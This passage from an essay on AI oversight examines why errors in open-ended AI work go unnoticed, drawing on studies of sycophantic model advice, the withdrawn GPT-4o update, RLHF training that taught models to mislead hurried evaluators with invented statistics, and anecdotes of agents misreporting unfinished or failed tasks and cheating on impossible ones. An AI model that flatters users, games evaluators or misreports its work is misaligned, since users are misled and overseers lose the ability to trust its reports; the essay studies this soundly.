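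To measure how common sycophancy is, the researchers needed cases in which agreeing with the user was wrong by some outside standard. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, keeping only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven leading models affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of cases on average. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home if there are no bins. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

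Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four conflicts where the Reddit verdict had gone against the poster, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the verdict. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with a model that was either sycophantic or critical. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies, compared with the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

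| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants who received flattering replies felt more justified and less inclined to apologise, yet rated the replies more highly. They also trusted the model more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one. Changing the tone did not significantly affect how justified people felt. Telling them that the reply came from an AI did not either, although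 they rated it lower. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

In the imagined conflicts, the flattering reply was wrong as judged by an outside verdict, but the participants had nothing at stake. Participants in the live chats did have something at stake, but there was no outside verdict on who had behaved badly. Some of them were presumably in the right, and for them the critical model was the misleading one. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The gap between the two groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism on people's self-assurance. All the participants were in the United States, and the experiments measured feelings and intentions within a single session, with no follow-up on the friendships.

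Even so, the results suggest why people so rarely discover that personal advice was bad. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Yet that person is best placed to show that the advice was wrong, and isn't in the chat. Suppose a man takes the advice, doesn't apologise, and his friend stops calling. He can conclude that the advice ended the friendship, or that his friend was as unreasonable as the reply implied. If he concludes the latter, then like the physician, he takes an outcome he helped to cause as confirmation that he was right.

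### A flattering model that was withdrawn in four days

One failure of this kind surfaced loudly. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

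OpenAI then reviewed the update. The results on its standard sets of test questions generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared a small number of users on the new version with users on the old one, those given the new version seemed to like it. Experts inside the company also talked to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test results and user reactions despite these experts' unease. Willison (2025), an outside commentator, considered this decision the biggest mistake of the affair.

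The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained that the model had become fawning, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first public statement, the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

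This failure was loud because of several conditions that are missing when one person gets one flattering answer. Users could compare the new model with the one they had used a few days earlier. They could post its replies, and strangers could see the problem at a glance. OpenAI had also published guidelines for its models' behavior that explicitly discourage sycophancy, so people were complaining about a breach of a standard the company had already accepted.

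The number of users mattered too, as it does with crashes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put it at 500 million a week. If one user in 100,000 had recognised the change and complained in public, there would have been 5,000 complaints. The same fault in an assistant with 2,000 users would probably have produced none.

Users' irritation is a less dependable signal than a crash. It works when flattery is sudden and crude, but poorly when a model has always been moderately agreeable, because users have no earlier version to compare it with. Cheng and colleagues found the 51% because they had collected cases with a human verdict. The complaints also exposed the model's flattery but not the consequences of its individual answers. OpenAI says that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on such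 a reply, and nobody knows how many people did.

### Strategy and the path not taken

In strategy, people often care about a measurable result, such as profit, and can wait for it. But they never see what the choices they rejected would have produced.

Hogarth and colleagues describe a manager who hires only candidates who score above 10 on a test. She finds out how those candidates perform, but never how the rejected ones would have performed. If the company also gives new recruits excellent mentors, their performance will partly reflect the mentoring, and the test will look better than it is. The same thing happens when an AI draws up the shortlist and the manager approves it. If the shortlist leaves out the best candidate, the manager sees no sign of the mistake, because that candidate goes to work somewhere else.

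The mistake of abandoning a good option can also go unnoticed. A manager may drop a new process after a bad first month and never learn that it would have succeeded within a year. Denrell and March named this the "hot stove" effect. Studying successful companies doesn't solve the problem, because the companies that followed the same strategy and failed are no longer around to study.

Mistakes are also hard to detect because a plan's success depends partly on chance events, such as a competitor cutting its prices or going bankrupt. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the advice behind it, and detecting even a substantial decline in quality takes many outcomes.

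Suppose that good advice leads to success in 50% of cases, and that an overseer begins approving worse advice that leads to success in only 45%. To detect the difference, a researcher compares two equally large groups of cases, one for each kind of advice. She makes two conventional demands. If there is really no difference, she wants at most a 5% chance of concluding that there is one (the significance level). If the true rates are 50% and 45%, she wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power). A standard approximation gives the number of cases needed in each group:

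n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square bracket measures how much chance moves the outcomes around, and the denominator is the square of the difference she is looking for. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.45:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

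She needs about 1,560 cases in each group, or 3,120 in all. A consultancy that advises on 40 comparable decisions a year would take 39 years to fill one group. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many. With only 100 cases in each group, the worse advice would look at least as good as the better advice about one time in four.

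These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the cases are independent and comparable, everyone agrees on what success is, and chance decides which case gets which advice. In ordinary business, firms in trouble may be more likely to seek advice, which would make the advice look harmful even if it helped.

A randomised trial in Kenya shows how much work it takes to see the effect of business advice. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses, including fast-food joints, poultry farms and cybercafes. Half, chosen at random, got a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The others got a business training guide, and earlier research had found that people hardly use such guides. The adviser answered questions with three to five practical suggestions, and the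 average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions during the trial.

On average, the researchers detected no effect on revenue and profit. The working paper estimated a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But the researchers had planned in advance to look separately at firms that were performing above and below the median before the trial. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in Management Science, reports that the AI adviser made the weaker firms do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger firms may have gained over 15%. The loss is better established than the gain. The working paper put the loss at about 8%, with a confidence interval entirely below zero, while the interval for the stronger firms just included zero.

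Owners of weaker and stronger firms sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics and received similar advice. When Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict from the adviser's answers whether an owner's firm was weak or strong, it did no better than chance. The owners differed in which suggestions they acted on. Among owners of weaker firms, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Owners of stronger firms picked out ideas that suited their circumstances. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers describe a cybercafe that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that introduced a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers. This part of the analysis was exploratory,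 so it is weaker evidence than the difference in performance.

The owners in this trial acted as overseers, each reading a list of suggestions and deciding which were good enough to act on. Many owners of weaker firms apparently approved the wrong ones. They had little chance of noticing, because "lower your prices" is reasonable advice, a small firm's revenue goes up and down anyway, and no owner could see what her business would have earned without the discount. The harm did not show in the average across the whole trial either, because the stronger firms' gains offset it.

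The trial could use 640 firms, far fewer than 3,120, because revenue and profit carry more information than a record of success or failure. The researchers also surveyed every firm three times beforehand and four times afterwards, and adjusted for its earlier performance. The figures are based on what owners reported over two months, and GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about current models, though the owners' difficulty in seeing the effect does not depend on the model's age.

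### Writing and the defence of taste

Readers can judge an essay without waiting for an outcome, because they have the whole text. But when one competent reader approves a weak essay and another objects, the first can say their tastes differ, which is often true.

How often a mistake in writing stays quiet depends on how much good readers agree. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects measurements from many studies, including one by Chakrabarty and colleagues in 2025 in which readers chose the better of two excerpts. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when two readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 for readers from graduate creative writing programmes and from 0.08 to 0.26 for lay readers. If each excerpt in a pair is equally likely to win, two trained readers chose the same one roughly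 70% to 84% of the time and two lay readers 54% to 63%, compared with 50% by chance.

Training helps a good deal, but two trained readers still disagreed on about one comparison in four. Agreement also depends on what readers are judging. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* lists agreement values of 0.71 to 0.75 for experts deciding whether a narrator is unreliable, and 0.27 to 0.48 for experts testing stories for craft. When seven raters scored the quality of arguments, their agreement was at most 0.22 on a similar scale. Such low agreement makes it harder to rely on reviewers to oversee an AI by judging how well it argues.

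Similar splits appear within a single text. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored the same Korean essays on many criteria. They agreed fairly well about organisation but poorly about creativity and whether the Korean sounded natural, even after the researchers averaged the three scores to reduce the influence of any one reader. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) found that people changed their own ratings of AI-generated stories after they had time to reflect, raising them for stories in a clinical tone and lowering them for melancholic ones. It also found that readers often disagreed strongly about stories with middling average scores, so an average of 4.5 could easily be a mixture of admiration and dislike.

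*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats this disagreement as a normal feature of creative work, and cites a study in which specialists in language technology differed considerably over how novel AI-generated research ideas were. If that is right, much of the disagreement involves no mistake. But mistakes are then harder to distinguish from differences of taste, because both appear as disagreement.

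Suppose a publisher has a second editor reread everything the first one approves, and two competent editors disagree about 25% of manuscripts. The first editor grows careless, and the disagreement rate rises to 30%. Each objection on its own still looks like an ordinary disagreement. By the formula above, the publisher would need about 1,250 rereadings from before the change and as many from after it to detect the rise reliably.

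Even when opinions of the same work clash, it is hard to say who is wrong. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that in 1975 a man named Ross retyped Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, which had won the National Book Award, and submitted it under a false name. The publisher Houghton Mifflin praised the writing but turned the book down. Its editors may have missed a great novel, the prize jury may have overrated it, or the editors may have liked it well enough but doubted that it would sell. It would be just as hard to show that an approval was wrong.

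*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* also cites evidence that readers can agree. A 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile found extremely high agreement about the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. One plausible explanation is that teenagers' work varies enormously in quality, and readers agree when the differences are large. If so, agreement should be lowest when all the drafts are competent, as those from current language models almost always are. Other readers would then be least able to show that an overseer chose badly when she was choosing between two fluent drafts.

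### Ethics and the missing outcome

A company that follows bad strategic advice may go bankrupt, but in ethics it is often unclear what event could show that advice was wrong. Suppose a woman asks whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. She moves him, and he is safe but unhappy. Both facts are relevant to her question, but neither determines whether his safety should have counted for more than his wishes.

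Appealing to experts doesn't settle the matter, because experts disagree too. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a professional. For each case, such as a patient who refuses treatment, the trainer rated the possible responses against four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and marked one as right. The program could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. Medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole frameworks, so the program could only predict what its own trainer would advise. If another ethicist objected to its answer, the objection might show only that the two ethicists disagreed.

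Moral advice has no answer key, so researchers have asked people how good AI advice seems to them. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column in The New York Times. Nine hundred participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The Decoder reports that they found the AI's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and that the two did not differ significantly on nuance. When the work first appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such studies with some skepticism because the column's questions are so difficult.

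The word "perceived" in the paper's title matters because a rater who marks advice as morally correct is reporting her own judgment of it. If the model gives subtly bad advice on five of the 50 dilemmas, in prose as considerate as the rest, the ratings will reveal those five only if the raters notice what is wrong. Errors that a typical reader would overlook won't lower the average rating, however many raters there are. High ratings are therefore good evidence that people will approve of the advice, but much weaker evidence that the advice is morally correct.

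Raters may also respond to things that have little to do with ethics. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing which came from people and which from GPT-4. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, argues that the model's advantage came from its style. Undergraduates wrote the human answers in that study, so polish could have made a large difference. Style less obviously explains a victory over a professional columnist.

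The sycophancy experiments give a more direct reason for doubt. Participants rated replies more highly when the replies sided with the person they were imagining themselves to be, against the crowd's verdict. Their ratings therefore did not track agreement with that verdict, which was the only outside standard available. The comparison with Appiah's column isn't perfect, because the people who rated the column were judging other people's dilemmas and had less reason to want a particular answer.

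For someone who thinks moral correctness is simply what a community approves, the approval of these 900 people is the right kind of evidence. But a quick rating by someone recruited online is a poor substitute for the view a community would hold after discussion, and *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* found that even a little reflection changes how people rate a story.

### Errors that nobody would defend

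Many mistakes in open-ended work are clear-cut. A biography may give the wrong year of birth, an essay may contradict on page nine what it asserted on page two, and advice about an inheritance may rely on a law that doesn't exist. Recognizing these mistakes doesn't depend on taste or moral theory. Any careful reader who had the facts would agree that an overseer who approved such work had made a mistake.

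Ethical errors can be obvious too. Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, and the models endorsed the actions in 47% of cases on average. In one statement, the user was thinking of pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. People who disagree about abortion or animal rights can still agree that forging a signature to get work accepted is wrong.

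This objection refutes the claim that open-ended work has no standards, but it gives less reason to think that failures in such work are loud. A wrong year of birth, like the wrong sudoku grid in the drawer, stays hidden until someone checks it.

Some plain errors go unnoticed because no single overseer sees enough to catch them. For example, two flatmates who have quarrelled about money might each describe the quarrel to the same AI model in separate chats, and the model might tell each of them that the other behaved badly and owes an apology. Anyone who read both conversations would see that the model had contradicted itself, without having to decide who was right. But each flatmate would see only their own conversation, find it fair and helpful, and give it a thumbs-up.

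## Do overseers miss more errors in open-ended work, or only hear about fewer?

We could be seeing few oversight failures in open-ended work only because few of the missed errors come to light. Overseers could also be missing more errors there, which would be worse. The number of visible failures depends on both how often overseers miss errors and how often missed errors come to light, so counting those failures can't show how much each contributes.

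To measure the miss rate, an experimenter must know which outputs are wrong while the overseer doesn't. This is easy to arrange for a program that fails its tests but close to impossible for a corporate strategy, because the experimenter would have to know the right strategy. Researchers therefore tend to use tasks with known answers and make them hard to judge by limiting the overseer's time or information. The results apply to open-ended work only to the extent that these hurried judgments resemble careful judgments about questions that can't be checked.

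### Known answers and hurried overseers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a widely cited experiment of this kind, in which people judged the work of small language models before and after RLHF. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the experiment used much the same design for two very different tasks.

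In the reading task, an evaluator saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), a question about it, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. The evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would have taken about 15. The answers treated as correct were also human judgments, made by groups of three to five people without a time limit.

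In the programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem. They could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem in the original collection, which has an average of 34 per problem.

Wen and colleagues trained the model with automatic scorers instead of live human raters. For reading, they tried one scorer trained on people's judgments of such answers and another trained on chatbot users' preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

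| Task and training signal | Time limit | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scorer trained on this task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, scorer trained on chatbot preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their work more often. Carelessness does not explain the increase, since evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

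After training, the models' mistakes were harder to spot. The reading model had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other partway through its argument. Once trained, it argued consistently and supported its arguments with invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests but still failed the full set of tests. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests even more.

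Evaluators approved a larger share of wrong answers in reading than in programming, both before and after training. This doesn't show that people miss more when they can't run anything, because the two tasks used different evaluators, material and time limits. Reading questions also had only two answers to choose from, so an evaluator guessing at random would have approved half of the wrong ones. Neither task was open-ended. A more informative result is that training multiplied the miss rate by 1.5 to 1.6 in all three rows, so being able to run the program did not protect evaluators from the rise.

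### What a second team found

The training behind these figures had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the experiment and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that their trained reading model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The cause was in the code, which cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The scorers never saw the passage at all. When a model can't find the right answer and its scorer can't recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to sound right.

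Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the chatbot-preference scorer, using a newer model, full passages and a prompt that asked the model to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. The model also no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but probably not all of the original result.

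In a reply printed with Chandna and colleagues' critique, Wen's side says that many companies also cut long inputs during training. It says it deliberately hid the passage from the scorer to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. This is a reasonable description of hurried raters, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

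Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and none of the human evaluations. In programming, the software cut about a third of the problem descriptions, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. Their critique therefore weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it casts much less doubt on the measurements of human evaluators. Evaluators given three minutes approved about two thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to persuade, regardless of what had gone wrong in its training.

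Evidence from less clear-cut tasks points the same way but doesn't show how often raters miss errors. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers given a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, the same training increased weasel words by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Ratings and misleading language both rose, but raters may have noticed the weasel words and given top marks anyway.

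In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbot answers in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. Overseers of open-ended work might fail in a similar way. But each round changed both the tasks and the evaluation form, so harder material is only one possible cause.

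### AI reviewers and rules written in prose

Software projects offer a better comparison because many now keep open-ended text, in the form of instruction files, beside the code. These files give coding agents rules in ordinary language, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. Agents act on these rules, but no compiler or test can determine whether a rule is true, current or worth having.

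Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 proposed changes to instruction files. In 949, reviewers commented on other parts of the proposal, usually code, but not on the instructions. Nearly 72% of the changes received no substantive review of the instructions. Some errors in prose therefore get through because the overseer never looks at the text.

Yang and colleagues also tested what AI reviewers find when they do look. They collected concerns that human reviewers had raised, removed the mistaken ones, and gave three AI products the same proposals and access to the whole project. Two human judges compared the AI reviews with 1,912 concerns. A concern counted as covered only if the judge could quote a passage from the AI's review that made the same point.

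OpenCode covered 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together, the three covered 6.9%. The table gives the percentages for some categories.

| What the human reviewer questioned | Concerns | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command or link that does not work | 134 | 4.5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Out-of-date content | 69 | 7.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| A false statement about the project | 199 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
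| A reference to something that never existed | 38 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spelling or layout | 76 | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Something missing | 648 | 4.2% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| A rule too trivial to include | 146 | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Whether the rule should exist at all | 98 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 1.0% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the best reviewers reach about 5–7% on concerns that outside facts can settle, but the best reaches only 2.2% on a group they call warrant. Warrant covers the last two rows of the table, along with whether a rule is in the right place and addresses the right reader.

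The pattern is less regular than this contrast suggests. Whether a rule should exist is among the purest questions of judgment in the study, yet two of the reviewers did as well on it as on false statements. They found none of the references to things that never existed, though searching the project would expose many of them. With only 38 cases, they could have found none even if their true detection rate were as high as about 8%. Coverage was also very low in every row, so the more important result is that the AI reviewers' findings overlapped little with the human reviewers' in any category.

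Part of that gap may not be error, because a second human reviewer would presumably raise some different points too, and the AI reviewers got no credit for valid concerns that no human had mentioned. The list also can't be used to measure how many errors people miss, because it contains only what they noticed. But some cases are clear failures. In one project, a human reviewer objected that a file described a nonexistent folder, while OpenCode praised the same file for its correct folder structure.

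AI reviewers seem to do much better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark on which single tools found 20–32% of the problems and another on which the strongest tool found 73–77%. The gap between code and prose is large enough to take seriously, but it isn't direct evidence of a higher miss rate in prose, because the benchmarks differ in material and scoring. Yang and colleagues also caution that vendors' own benchmarks can be self-serving. The gap applies to AI overseers, and human overseers might show a smaller one or none.

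### Seeming good and being good

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay of April 2026, believes the problem is getting worse in one respect. In his experience, AIs are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially when the work is hard to check. He calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects that training rewarded work that graders could not assess properly, and that models picked up habits that impressed the graders. He doesn't think the models are sabotaging anything.

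He claims that the share of wrong outputs falls while the miss rate rises, so people can end up worse off even though the model has improved. For example, if the share of wrong outputs falls from 40% to 30% but the miss rate rises from 40% to 60%, the share of outputs that are both wrong and approved rises from 16% to 18%.

Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style in which tasks can be interrupted. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed, and the model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. On another occasion, a model ran a script to set up new machines, the script failed with error messages, and the model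 reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines.

Both failures came to light because something did not work. For conceptual work and writing, where he thinks models barely try, his evidence is mostly his own assessment of their output. We would expect this if errors in such work are quiet, but the lack of clear-cut examples also makes it hard for others to judge how common those errors are.

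Other evidence partly supports his claim. In Wen and colleagues' study, programs passed more of the tests people wrote without becoming more correct. In the coding-agent logs that Tang and colleagues studied, misreported work made up a growing share of breakdowns, though the trend was statistically weak. Greenblatt also cites Anthropic's own figure that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, much as earlier models did.

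There are also good reasons to be cautious about Greenblatt's account. He runs agents unsupervised for long periods on very hard tasks, and he expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming where a person follows along. He worked mainly with two models, and his projects changed around the time he switched between them. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by a significant margin. Greenblatt doubts that the company's tests cover work like his, but he had not used the model when he wrote.

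A claim about the speed of two trends needs measurements of both. Someone would have to take comparable tasks at two dates and score each result twice, once as a hurried user would and once after checking it thoroughly. If Greenblatt is right, the gap between the scores should widen as models improve. Without such measurements, his essay is a valuable report from an experienced and attentive user, but it cannot establish a trend. He does make a checkable prediction, giving about a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. He expects similar problems to persist where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

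### Is checking easier than producing?

Greenblatt's last condition relates to an older dispute about whether checking is generally much easier than producing. If it is, overseers can still check the work of AI systems that outperform them, and miss rates might stay low even where nothing else exposes an error.

In 2022, while working on alignment at OpenAI, Leike argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation across a wide range of fields. He notes that most computer scientists believe some problems have solutions that are quick to check but very slow to find. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play. Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and companies assess employees in a small fraction of the time the employees spend working.

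His most interesting example is academic research, where reviewers have no objective score to go by. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and four reviews of it take about 12. Yet when the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. Chance accounts for much of that agreement, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Even when the committees agree, they may both have overlooked the same flaw.

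The opposing case is that checking can be harder than producing. A program that eventually stops can be written in one line, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Leike's argument from computer science concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it shows only that checking is easier than producing for those problems.

A defender of Leike's view can reply that overseers don't have to judge every possible program. They can reject anything they can't follow and ask for something simpler, or for a proof. They can also get help finding flaws. Someone may need weeks to find a security hole, but can then demonstrate it by breaking in. Leike cites an experiment in which model-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone.

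Both replies are weaker when the work has been selected for winning approval. An overseer can send back work that she knows she doesn't understand, but she has no reason to send back work whose errors persuade her. A critic in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that selecting research plans that look promising to a human reviewer also selects plans that fool the reviewer. On this view, Leike's examples are reassuring mainly because few of the papers and smartphones in them were optimised against the people judging them. An overseer who approves work is also in effect confirming that no flaws remain, which is a different task from confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out.

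Leike concedes that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, and he leaves open how much easier checking is than doing the work when there is no feedback from the real world. For example, if a suspicious program is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. Advice and strategy normally have to be checked without that feedback, because nobody can try them out before deciding.

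In open-ended work, much depends on whether the overseer can settle a critic's objection. If an AI critic points out that a legal memo cites a law that doesn't exist, the overseer can look it up, and Leike's approach works well. If the critic objects that a plan underestimates a competitor, the overseer has to judge the objection much as she would judge the plan. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* makes a similar distinction within alignment research, some parts of which seem easier to evaluate than others. An overseer therefore needs to know which parts of the work she can check, and a general answer to whether checking is easier than producing would be of little use to her.

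Everyday evidence that checking is easy is also skewed toward successes. People remember the frauds that auditors caught and the bugs that reviewers found, but they never learn of the errors that checkers missed and nothing else exposed. The impression that checking usually works is therefore least reliable in domains where missed errors tend to stay hidden.

### Why hardly anyone measures the surfacing rate

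All these studies concern the miss rate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, nobody used the wrong programs that were approved, so no user could discover the errors. Yang and colleagues did look at what happened later. Where the outcome was on record, developers acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers had missed. But the developers knew of these concerns because a human had raised them, and it is unknown how many would have surfaced otherwise.

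To measure the surfacing rate, a researcher would have to identify work that was wrongly approved, let it go into use, and wait to see which errors came to light without the overseer's help. But if she knows that medical or financial advice is wrong, she can hardly keep quiet for a year to see whether the client notices.

She could instead have experts re-examine old approvals, then check the records to see which of the errors they found had already come to light. This is feasible in programming because projects keep their old versions, error reports and fixes. Advisers rarely keep comparable records, and the experts' re-examination would itself be a judgment that others could dispute. Starting from known scandals and corrections would not be a substitute, because they include only errors that have surfaced.

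The study would also need a large sample, especially in domains where few errors surface. Suppose that 20% of the advice is wrong, the overseer approves half of that wrong advice, and 2% of the approved errors surface within the year. To find ten surfaced errors, the researcher would need 500 wrong approvals, which her experts would have to find by re-examining 5,000 pieces of advice.

Overseers can miss a large share of errors even in tasks with known answers. There are signs that they miss more in open-ended work, particularly when the overseers are AI systems, but no study here compares the same overseers on equally serious errors with equal time. A comparison within programming, between silent defects and ones that crash the program, would be cleaner. The case that missed errors surface less often in open-ended work is strong, though nobody has quantified it. It rests on how such work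 is used and on examples like the small businesses in Kenya, whose owners could not see that the AI's advice was costing them money.

The two rates are probably also connected. Overseers learn little from mistakes that never surface, so a low surfacing rate can keep the miss rate high.

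## When does code that passes its tests still hide an error?

A program with a silent defect runs normally and passes its tests, so an overseer who approves it gets no sign that she has made a mistake.

### What passing a test leaves open

Passing a test shows only that the program is right for the inputs tested, and testers can rarely try every input. A function that takes two ordinary 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs. A machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

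Tests are therefore a sample. If a defect affects a share f of all inputs and a tester draws n inputs at random, the chance that at least one of them exposes the defect is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a defect affects 1% of inputs, ten randomly chosen tests will catch it about 10% of the time, 100 tests about 63% and 300 tests about 95%. Good testers do better than this by choosing difficult cases, where defects are more likely. But running ten versions of the same easy case is in effect running one test, because they will probably all pass or all fail together.

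Running more tests doesn't help when the specification omits a requirement, because the expected answers are worked out from the specification and the tests will probably omit it too. For example, a request for a login page rarely says that typing database commands into the password box shouldn't let anyone in, so a page with that flaw can pass every login test. Tests can miss security holes like those that Baumann and colleagues had to look for with a scanner in this way.

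### A refund that the tests ignore

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted a silent defect in a billing program as part of an experiment. The program should add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The defective version ignores refunds as well. Simplified to a single member, it might look like this:

```python
def total(entries):
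    result = 0
    for status, amount in entries:
        if status == "approved":
            result += amount
    return result
```

A correct version would have two more lines, which subtract the amount when the status is "refunded". Here is what the defective version returns for three inputs:

| Entries | Correct total | Total returned |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved charge of 50, cancelled charge of 20 | 50 | 50 |
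| Approved charge of 50, refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

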